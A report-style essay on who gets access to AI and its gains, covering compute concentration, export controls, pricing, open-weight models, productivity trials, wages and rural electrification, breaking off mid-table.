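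Nvidia spent only about a quarter of its revenue making the products it sold in the year to January 2025, so it could have charged much less. But a lower price would have saved its customers money without producing many more chips, because TSMC and the makers of memory chips were already struggling to meet demand. Nvidia does have a say in who gets chips first. Its four or five largest customers have brought in about half of its data centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power.

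Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate converts every chip into a number of H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, based on how many calculations it can do. It is approximate because some chips suit some jobs better than others and the data miss some owners. Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* finds that about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself.

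Most others cannot afford to build on this scale. The World Bank reports that the five companies were expected to invest more than $750 billion in 2026, which is more than Argentina's yearly national income.

### Models and apps

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, which sell their own chatbots. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers were using in December 2025.

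| Developer | Compute in use (H100s) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

These five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used only 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The companies that own the rest use it for other work or rent it to many other businesses. A start-up in Nairobi can rent a few chips by the hour, but not a million of them.

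Companies can also refuse access further along the supply chain. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding app Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. From January 2026, Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses, which forced ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to leave. Meta argued that the service was meant for customer support and that chatbots strained it. Critics pointed out that Meta's own chatbot stayed. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while it investigated. Such a ban matters most to people who do much of their internet use inside WhatsApp, like the teachers in Sierra Leone who preferred an AI assistant there to web search.

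### When every step adds a markup

Several monopolies in a row restrict supply more than one does. In the earlier example of 100 possible buyers, the product cost 10 to supply, and a single seller charged 55 and sold to 45 people. Suppose instead that a cloud company has a monopoly on computing power and an app maker has a monopoly on the app that uses it. If the app maker pays w for each unit of computing power, its most profitable price is

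p = (100 + w) / 2

which is halfway between its own cost and the most that anyone would pay. At that price it sells (100 − w) / 2 units, so the cloud company earns (w − 10) × (100 − w) / 2. The cloud company's profit is highest when w is 55. The app then costs 77.5, and only 22 or 23 people buy it. With a third monopolist in the chain, about 11 people would buy. Each extra monopoly halves the number of buyers.

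If one company owned both steps, it would charge 55, sell to 45 people and earn more than the two separate companies together. This is why the World Bank thinks companies that own several steps can make AI cheaper. Google comes closest, since it designs chips and runs data centres, models and apps. But a company like that can also refuse to supply rivals or charge them more, and a newcomer would then have to build several steps at once. Real markups are probably smaller than in the example, because big buyers can bargain. Competition at any one step also removes that step's markup, so rivalry between model makers helps users even though a few companies control chips and data centres.

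### Compute North and Compute South

Most countries have no AI chips that the public can rent. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed all the data centre locations of six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023, and recorded which of Nvidia's AI chips customers could use at each. They found 187 locations in 39 countries. Only 101 of these, in 30 countries, had any of the chips. China had 27 and the United States 22, for a total of 49, almost as many as the other 28 countries combined.

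| Group | Countries | Best chips on offer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17 | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023), suited to training models | United States, China, Japan, France, India |
| Compute South | 13 | V100 (2017), suited to running models | Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Taiwan, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | All others | None | Nigeria, Pakistan, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

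(The study counts Hong Kong separately from China.)

Customers could rent the H100, the newest chip at the time, in nine places, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. In Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, they could rent only the V100.

American export controls kept the H100 out of China, but they don't explain why Latin America had nothing newer than the V100. Lehdonvirta and colleagues drew two main explanations from interviews with ten experts. New chips may reach the United States first because Nvidia has its headquarters and strongest sales network there, in which case other countries would catch up. Alternatively, the gap could last because cloud companies may put their best chips where the first big AI developers were and keep them there, since developers elsewhere can send training jobs to America with little loss of speed.

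The study counts locations, so a site with 50 chips counts as much as one with 50,000. The experts thought American sites had more chips of every type, which would make the real gap wider. The study also leaves out Google's own chips and private data centres, and it is now three years old. The OECD describes the method in *The geography of AI compute* and plans to repeat the count with nine cloud companies, but it won't measure the number of chips then either.

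More recent figures show a similar pattern. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific region host more than 90% of the leading companies' projected AI compute. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026).

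A lack of local chips does little to stop people from using AI. Norway and the United Arab Emirates were both in the Compute Desert in 2023, and now have some of the highest shares of AI users in the world. A chatbot can answer from another continent with only a short delay. Location matters more for voice assistants, where a delay spoils the conversation, and for hospitals or ministries that can't legally send data abroad. It also affects which governments have power over AI, which was the main interest of Lehdonvirta and colleagues. A government can inspect or block what happens in a data centre on its own soil much more easily than in one abroad.

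A country doesn't necessarily control the data centres built on its soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information to examine 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Projects worth another 36% had no identifiable operator, so American companies ran about three quarters of the investment whose operator is known. Chinese companies ran 5% of the total, though that is probably an undercount because China publishes little. A 2018 American law lets investigators demand data from American companies even if the data are stored abroad. A Chinese law may give China's government similar reach.

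### American limits on chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the restrictions worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule let eighteen close allies buy almost freely, while around two dozen countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries faced a basic cap of about 50,000 H100 chips each up to 2027, though approved cloud companies could build more.

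India and Luxembourg had the same basic cap of about 50,000 chips. OpenAI alone was using about 35 times that much compute by the end of 2025. The cap would not have mattered for most poor countries for years, because nobody was planning to install anywhere near 50,000 chips there.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, after American chip companies and allied governments had objected to it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, nobody was sure for the next 18 months which parts still applied. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the American government got 25% of the revenue.

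A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule mainly targets remote access, which lets a Chinese company use chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia without importing any. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

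The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which together have about 600 million people. The American Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing controls in ways that threaten national security. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the government sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being passed on from the five countries. He also reports $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips involved may have gone to China.

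The security concern is genuine, since the same chips can train models for hacking or military use. The controls also have some effect. In October 2023, no cloud company in the census offered H100s in China, or the weaker versions that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. But allowing H200 sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese access to such chips is dangerous. Supporters of the sales answer that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. If the controls push those companies to buy from Huawei instead, China's chip industry could grow stronger.

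The new rule also favours American companies. Purchases by companies with headquarters in the United States don't need a licence in the five added countries, although exporters must report them. A Brazilian company building a data centre in São Paulo now needs permission from Washington for its chips, while Amazon does not. Britain's old bans on exporting machinery also mixed security with the protection of manufacturers. The licence requirement makes it harder for non-American companies to supply AI to Brazilians, although it is not a ban and few people there will notice it when they open a chatbot.

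### The Pax Silica declaration

The United States also tries to shape the supply chain through agreements with other governments. In December 2025, it launched the Pax Silica declaration, in which governments promise to protect sensitive technology, secure supplies of everything from minerals to AI models, and look for joint investments. The World Bank lists 14 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, India, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. None is in Africa or Latin America, though the Democratic Republic of Congo mines about half of the world's tantalum, a metal used in chips.

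The World Bank notes that the signatories tend to depend on the United States for defence and trade more than it depends on them. It argues that this dependence can influence which technology a government chooses, even without any threat. The countries may also have joined to attract investment, and the World Bank doesn't separate the two motives. Signing doesn't guarantee easy access to chips. Singapore signed, but it is one of the five countries for which exporters now need a licence.

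### Free users, paying users and countries left out

AI companies ration their products mainly by price and by usage limits, which are tighter for people who pay less. Some limit is unavoidable because every answer uses computing power. In March 2025, so many people used ChatGPT to make pictures in the Studio Ghibli style that OpenAI delayed the feature for free users, then capped how many images they could make. Anthropic set weekly limits for paying subscribers in August 2025, after a few ran its coding tool day and night.

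A shortage of chips forces AI companies to limit use, but each company decides how strict the limit is. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training new models, and the rest to serve customers. If it had used everything for customers, it could have answered roughly twice as many questions, but it would have fallen behind its rivals. People who will never pay for a subscription have little say in that choice, though they may later benefit from the better models the research produces.

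Companies sometimes charge less in poorer countries. In August 2025, OpenAI began selling a cheaper subscription in India for 399 rupees a month, about $4.50, compared with $20 for its standard one. In November it offered Indians a free year of the cheaper plan. Like Jio's free mobile data, the offer widened access immediately, and it may also get people used to a product whose price could rise later.

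OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from such countries, wherever they operate. It argued that those governments could force companies to hand over data or help with military work, and that the companies could use Claude to train rival models. Preventing the training of rival models also protects Anthropic's business. Ordinary people in China are little affected, because they have good Chinese chatbots and their own government blocks most American ones, but Iranians have fewer alternatives.

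Regulation can also lead a company to limit where it releases its models. In 2024, Meta chose not to offer the European Union its new models that could process images, complaining that the rules there were unpredictable. Critics saw this as a way to put pressure on regulators.

### Models that companies hold back

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a few dozen organisations but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix as many as possible before attackers had a similar tool. The first users included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's best public model at the time.

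The security argument is strong, because attackers can't use a flaw that a company has already fixed. But a small release protects the organisations on the list first. A bank in Kenya may run software that nobody on the list maintains, and it can't use the model to check its own systems. The World Bank worries about this kind of use, since up-to-date models matter most in fraud detection and defence against hackers. Anthropic also had limited compute, and the model was expensive to run. Those constraints favoured a small release too, and outsiders can't tell how much they counted compared with security.

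In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until the company improves its filters against misuse. Models that are already public remain available. Companies are worried about more than hacking. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons.

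The news site Axios reported that month that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones internal.

This would leave the public with older models while the companies used the best ones to write code and do research. Each company could then build its next model faster than competitors without that help. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic says that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. But releasing it anyway would not necessarily help the people who are left out, because poor countries have fewer resources to defend against attacks or recover from them. The strongest objection to withholding a model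 is that the company decides alone, using tests that outsiders mostly can't check.

### Falling prices and competition

The price of using a model of a given quality has fallen fast. The World Bank cites an estimate that processing a million tokens with a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 in late 2024. On average, the price halved about every three months.

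Competition drives much of this. The World Bank reports that the lead in model rankings has changed hands several times since early 2025, so no company has been able to charge whatever it likes for long. Better chips also cut the cost of each answer.

Falling prices make models that were once the best affordable to many more people, but the price of the best model available has not fallen in the same way, as the price of Mythos Preview shows. New models also do longer tasks, which use more tokens. If an AI agent reads and writes two million tokens to finish a task, at an average of $5 per million, the task costs $10. That is cheap next to an American programmer's wages, but it is more than three days' average income in a low-income country.

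### How far open-weight models make up for the limits

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. If a company raises its prices or leaves a country, people there can keep using the copies they have. Open-weight models also limit what other companies can charge, since customers can switch to them.

How much open models help depends on how far they trail the best closed models. One way to measure this lag is to count the months between the best closed model reaching a certain score on a test and an open model matching it. Epoch AI put the lag at between 5 and 22 months in 2024, depending on the test. In October 2025 it estimated an average of about three months. In late 2026 the best open models, which come from Chinese companies, are still some months behind the best publicly available models.

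If that continues, restrictions on closed models will mostly delay access rather than prevent it. But the lag is longer when measured against models that companies keep to themselves. And if models start improving twice as fast, an open model six months behind will be as far behind in ability as one a year behind is now.

The World Bank warns that the supply of open models may shrink. It uses data from Stanford University's AI Index to report the share of "notable", or more important, new models whose developers published the weights.

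| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open share of notable new models | 46% | 56% | 53% | 45% | 50% | 39% | 40% |

The Bank describes a steady decline in the open share of models, but the share rose in 2023 and slightly in 2025. The decline is also measured from 2020, the peak year. The figures count models regardless of quality, so they can't show whether the best open model is getting closer to the frontier. It seems to have come closer over these years, even as the open share fell.

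The Bank's account of why companies publish models is more worrying. The Bank argues that a company gives a model away when it expects to earn more from related products than it loses in model sales, and that this calculation can change. Meta was long the best-known American publisher of open models. It has since paused work on its largest one, Behemoth, and released a newer model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Countries that rely on open models now depend heavily on a few Chinese companies, which could also stop publishing their models, by choice or on their government's orders.

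A free model still needs a computer to run it. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion internal values, which take up 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so running one copy takes at least nine of them. Renting nine costs more than $20 an hour, at about $2.50 each. A ministry or a large company can afford that if many people share the cost, but the chips are probably American and the cloud company may be too. Smaller models run on a laptop or even a phone, but they are less capable.

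Open models also weaken some of the reasons for restricting closed ones. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. If open models stay a few months behind closed ones, any capability a company restricts as dangerous will soon be available to everyone, including attackers. Defenders gain some time, but only those with access to the restricted model can make full use of that time.

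## Does everyone who uses AI gain from it?

If AI helps customer support agents solve 15% more problems an hour, seven agents can do the work of eight. Their employer might then raise their pay, cut prices, keep the gain or dismiss the eighth agent. AI can therefore make its users more productive without making them better off. Researchers have run many trials of how well people work with AI, but they know much less about its effect on pay. They rely mostly on history to judge how much the owners of a technology keep.

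### Support agents in America and China

The 15% comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 support agents at a large American software firm. The firm gave them an assistant, built on an early GPT model, that read each customer chat and suggested replies. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The least skilled and least experienced agents solved about 30% more problems an hour, while the best gained very little. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

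This is probably because the model had learned from past chats how the best agents work, and its suggestions passed this on. New agents began to write more like the best ones. They also kept some of their gain when the software went down, so they had learned from it. The best agents got little in return, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether firms should pay workers whose data train such systems.

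In early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran a randomised trial with 5,940 support agents in their first year, giving 2,895 of them an AI assistant for four weeks. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that these agents identified problems 7.9% faster and that customers rated them 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. The effects were small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Customers came back with the same problem as often as before, so on average their chats were quicker and pleasanter but did not solve their problems any better.

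At Alibaba, too, weak customer service agents improved most, but the best fifth got worse. Customers rated these top agents lower and came back more often within three days. Agents there handle several chats at once, and the best ones seem to have spent longer away from each customer when they used the AI assistant.

### Business advice in Kenya

Running a business is a much less well-defined task than answering a customer. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues used Facebook adverts to recruit 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as poultry farms and fast-food shops. Half got free advice over WhatsApp from GPT-4, set up to act as a business mentor. The other half got a standard business guide, so that both groups had been offered help and neither had a special reason to exaggerate its results.

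On average, the AI adviser made no measurable difference to sales and profits. But in a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, owners who had been doing better than the median did about 15% better with AI, while those who had been doing worse than the median lost ground. The 2024 paper put the loss at about 8%, and the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts it at nearly 10%. The loss is better established than the gain, since the margin of error for the gain runs from just below zero to twice the estimate.

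The researchers found that weaker and stronger owners had asked similar questions and got similar advice, but had acted on different parts of it. They had first thought that weaker owners asked about harder problems. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they explain that weaker owners more often followed generic tips, such as cutting prices or spending more on adverts. Suppose a food stall sells a meal for 100 shillings that costs 80 to make. A 10% price cut halves the profit on each meal, so the stall has to sell twice as many to earn the same. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One car wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

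None of these owners was among Kenya's poorest. The typical participant was 26 years old and had a college degree, so the trial can't show what the same adviser would do for a market trader who left school at 12.

### Which result applies more widely?

All of these trials used models that are now well out of date, so the Kenyan losses might be due to flaws in GPT-4. A more recent trial, whose model has also been overtaken by newer ones, supports the customer service results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial, run in late 2025, in which 1,174 Argentine adults answered an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Some of them could use GPT-4.1. Participants had either completed more than half of a degree or similar course or had less education.

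Without AI, better-educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than less-educated ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical better-educated participant did better than about 71% of the less educated. AI raised both groups' scores but cut the gap to 0.14 standard deviations, about a quarter of what it had been. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. The less educated who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, but they were still 0.20 standard deviations behind the better educated who had used it. Participants who relied heavily on AI did well on the email regardless of effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked at the task.

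In a trial with 52 software engineers, those who used AI while learning a new programming tool scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who did not. Imas reports this result in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, and finds that most trials show the largest gains from AI for the least skilled, with notable exceptions.

Studies of programmers disagree about who gains most from AI. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 programmers, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26% and helped the less experienced more. They also cite a study of over 160,000 programmers that found gains mainly among the experienced. That study looked at programmers' ordinary work, so its results partly reflect who chose to use AI and who had learned to use it well. Skill with AI may also matter separately from skill at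 the job. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports an education experiment in which gains depended on how well people could direct the AI and judge its output, and a little training made the results less unequal without lowering the average.

The results depend more on what users have to do with the AI's answer than on the age of the model. An Alibaba agent could send a suggestion with one click, and most of the Argentine task was writing that the AI could draft. The Kenyan owners had to decide which of several plausible ideas to spend money on. The health workers in Kano faced a similar choice and could barely tell the AI's good advice from its bad.

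Better models should help weak users with more kinds of tasks, because they can finish more of the work themselves. An AI adviser that could see a stall's accounts might have warned its owner against cutting prices. But many of the facts that matter to a small business aren't written down, and a better model can't use them unless the owner shares them. Repeating the Kenyan trial with a late-2026 model would show how much of the loss was due to GPT-4's limitations.

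Firms also have trouble working out where AI would help. In *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, researchers told some of the firms how others had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for it than the rest. The World Bank reports that their revenue also almost doubled, though a few very successful start-ups can greatly raise such an average.

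### Pay and jobs

In a trial, researchers give an AI tool to everyone in one group, but outside trials people choose whether to use AI, and better-paid workers use it more. Suppose 60% of graduates use AI and become 10% more productive, while 20% of other workers use it and become 20% more productive. Average productivity then rises by 6% among graduates but only 4% among other workers, even though each non-graduate user gains twice as much. Imas thinks something like this explains why trials suggest AI narrows gaps between workers while data on use suggest it may widen them.

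American census figures in *Who Benefits from AI?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, show that among people who had used AI, 53% of those earning more than $150,000 said it made them more productive, compared with 30% of those earning under $25,000. But people can misjudge how AI affects their productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. Programming tools have improved a great deal since then.

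Trials can also mislead by giving everyone the same task. Lichtinger notes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that a junior lawyer drafts memos while a partner deals with clients. AI is better at drafting memos than at dealing with clients, so it may threaten the junior's job even if it helps juniors more than partners when both write memos.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe pay or hiring. They note that a firm might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them, or by replacing them with a more powerful system. The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records. AI had no detectable effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the data rule out an effect larger than 2%. Yet in firms that provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers said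 they saved more than an hour a day. Either the savings were smaller than workers thought, or they spent the time on other work that didn't raise their pay. The records stop in late 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own.

The World Bank finds that generative AI has cut monthly job adverts in South Asia by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. These occupations are a small share of all jobs, but they include many of the better-paid ones open to young graduates. Someone who never uses AI can lose work if a foreign client uses a chatbot instead.

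### What poorer countries stand to gain

Across all jobs, a smaller share is at risk from AI in poorer countries than in richer ones. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It could make 16.2% of jobs considerably more productive in the poorer group and 18.7% in the richer group. That is 3.6 jobs made more productive for every job at risk in poorer countries, compared with 1.3 in richer ones.

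These figures describe what AI could do to a job, whether or not people use it. Exposure to AI is about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, but internet users in high-income countries were 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT. Most of the gap in use must therefore come from barriers other than the kinds of job people do.

Economists often estimate the effect on a whole economy with a simple product:

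productivity gain = share of tasks done with AI × labour saved on those tasks × labour's share of their cost

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that firms in the United States would profitably use AI for 4.6% of tasks within ten years and save 27% of the labour on them. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of those tasks, so the productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 0.7% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed that AI could affect 60% of tasks, that using it would be profitable for half of those, and that it would save 40% of the labour. With the same labour share, the gain is 6.8%, nearly ten times as much. AI can do far more now than when they chose these numbers, which makes Acemoglu's look too low.

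The World Bank extended this approach to 52 countries and expects gains more than twice as large in advanced economies as in emerging and developing ones. In its most optimistic scenario, AI would raise potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. Poorer countries would still grow faster, but by 1.3 percentage points a year instead of 2.9, so they would catch up much more slowly.

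In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also expect a wider gap. They assume that a region's productivity gain depends on its exposure, preparedness and access, multiplied together. Exposure is the share of its workers in jobs that AI could affect. Preparedness is a score for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is whether the region can get the necessary technology, and it equals 1 unless something limits supply.

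| | United States | China | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Preparedness | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Productivity gain (United States = 100%) | 100% | 53% | 32% |
| Gain if poorer countries' access is 0.5 | 100% | 53% | 16% |

(The percentages follow from multiplying the figures above them. In the limited-access case, China keeps full access.)

Low-income countries have 70% of America's exposure to AI but only 45% of its preparedness, so preparedness matters more than exposure in this sector. If they matched America's preparedness but kept their own mix of jobs, they would get 70% of the American gain instead of 32%.

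When Cerutti and colleagues put these gains into a model of world trade and investment, American output is 5.6% higher after ten years in their optimistic scenario and 1.9% higher in their cautious one. The effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. If poorer countries have limited access, the effect in the United States is more than three times as large as in low-income countries. Better preparation narrows the gap but does not close it. The model has no unemployment and does not show who gains within a country. The 0.5 for limited access is an assumption.

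*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, covers 56 economies and reaches a similar conclusion for the short run. However, it also combines industries' exposure to AI with each country's readiness for it, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

These methods may understate what AI could do for poor countries, because they count only the jobs that people already have. They include the gain from a tool that makes a doctor 10% faster but miss the gain from one that gives useful advice in a village with no doctor, though the second could be worth far more to the people there. The World Bank bases much of its optimism on services like this. The trial in Kano tested a similar service, with disappointing results.

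### What inventors keep

Some people gain from AI by owning it. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to buyers through lower prices and better products.

Nordhaus arrived at this figure by estimating that innovators capture about 7% of an innovation's value at first, and that competition and imitation then reduce their share by about 20% a year. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever. If people value next year's money 9% less than this year's, the total benefit is worth about $1,111 today. The innovator earns $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that, which is worth $24 today, or 2.2% of the total.

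If the makers of AI also kept about 2% of the value it creates, even the enormous profits that investors expect would be small next to the gains for people who use AI or buy things it makes cheaper. People who do neither would gain little, so the wide differences in use between countries would matter more than the wealth of a few companies.

The rapid fall in AI prices suggests that competition is eroding profits faster than Nordhaus estimated. But Nvidia's wide profit margins and the concentration of computing power in a few companies suggest the opposite. If the owners of AI captured 30% of its value at first and lost only 10% of that share a year, the same calculation would give them 14%. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over all innovations, including many that earned little, and his data end before Google and Facebook became very large companies.

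AI could also make products cheaper without making people's lives better. The buyers in Nordhaus's study were mostly people with wages, and new technology usually left them with work to do. If AI translates a contract for a few cents, the client saves money but the translator loses a fee, and can end up worse off even if total value rises. Cheaper translation doesn't help someone without an income. Nordhaus also counted only the extra profit from having something new, not the ordinary return on machines and buildings. If AI did most paid work, the owners of data centres, chips, power stations and land could receive most of the income even if inventors kept only 2%.

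### Who had the power to claim a share

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, also an economist at MIT, argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise ordinary people's incomes. Wages rise if new technology makes employers want more workers and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. In medieval England, better mills and farming methods produced more food, but lords and the Church took most of the surplus. After 1793, the cotton gin, a machine that separated cotton fibre from seeds, made American planters rich and helped slavery spread, while the enslaved people who grew the cotton got none of the gain.

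British factory workers also waited a long time for large wage gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 but real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change partly to technologies such as railways, which created many new kinds of job, and partly to trade unions, factory laws and the spread of the vote.

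Allen explains the same figures mainly through investment. In his account, early industrial Britain was short of capital, so a large share of income went to profits, which owners reinvested in factories and equipment. Once there was enough capital for the workforce, wages began to keep up. The timing supports him, because wages sped up around 1840, before most working men in towns got the vote in 1867 and before unions got secure legal status in 1871. Before about 1840, rapid population growth and the wars with France had also held living standards down.

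Acemoglu and Johnson can reply that mass protests and the first effective factory laws came in the 1830s and 1840s, before most workers could vote. Investment also can't explain why enslaved people gained nothing from the cotton gin. Power clearly decided that case, but its role in raising British wages is harder to separate from the growth of capital and the new demand for labour.

In both accounts, wages rose only because employers needed more people as they built more factories and railways. If AI can do a clerk's work, a company that builds another data centre may not need another clerk. More investment would then not make wages catch up as they did after 1840, and workers who are easy to replace would have little power to demand a share of the gains.

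## What would have to change for AI's benefits to reach everyone?

The obstacles to using AI differ from place to place, so no single remedy would remove them all. A village without power needs electricity before cheaper subscriptions can help, and its residents may also need a model that can handle their language, such as Hausa. Governments have tried most of the obvious remedies with older technologies, and the results were very uneven.

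### Loans for American farmers

In 1935 the American government set up the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) to lend money for power lines to farms. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) describes how the loans worked. Farmers formed a cooperative, each paying $5 to join, then planned the route of the lines and found a supplier of cheap wholesale power. If the REA's staff thought the cooperative could repay the loan from its electricity sales, they lent it the money for 25 years at about 3% interest, when similar loans cost about 6%. A typical loan of $230,000 paid for 250 miles of line serving about 800 customers, or roughly three per mile. Repayments came to $1.36 a month per customer.

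Farmers got practical help as well as money. REA engineers cut the cost of a mile of line from $2,000 to $850, partly by doubling the distance between poles. The agency trained the cooperatives' managers and accountants, and wrote a model law for states where nobody was sure how to register a cooperative. Most private power companies stayed away because they thought they would lose money at the low rates the REA insisted on. Some sent people to farmers' meetings to stir up fears about the risk.

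About 3% of American farms had electricity in 1925, 10% in 1930 and over 90% in 1950. By 1940 the Rural Electrification Administration's lines had reached 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number connected.

Kitchens and Fishback estimated the loans' effects by comparing how counties changed over the 1930s. They adjusted for distance from existing lines because the REA favoured places near the grid. Counties that got loans received an average of $77 per farm, which raised the value of output per farm by about 5%. Farm output was falling in those years, so the loans mostly limited the decline. The loans also account for about 13% of the fall in infant mortality in those counties, but they had little effect on manufacturing or population. In the 1920s, counties that later got loans had done no better than the rest, which makes it more likely that the loans caused the gains.

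The programme was cheap. If the cooperatives had borrowed at the ordinary farm mortgage rate of 5%, their monthly payments would have been about 23% higher. Over the 25 years, the subsidy was worth about 19% of the amount borrowed, or $54 per customer in 1930s dollars. By 1960, fewer than 1% of the loans had payments more than 30 days overdue.

### Connections that Kenyan households didn't buy

American farmers wanted electricity and could pay for it over time. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram tested whether the same was true of poor households in western Kenya in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2019). They studied 2,289 unconnected households that lived near existing transformers in 150 rural communities. In 2014, households in half of the communities had eight weeks to buy a connection at a reduced price, which was set at random for each community. Households in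 the other half faced the usual price of $398.

| Price of a connection | Households that took it |
|---|---|
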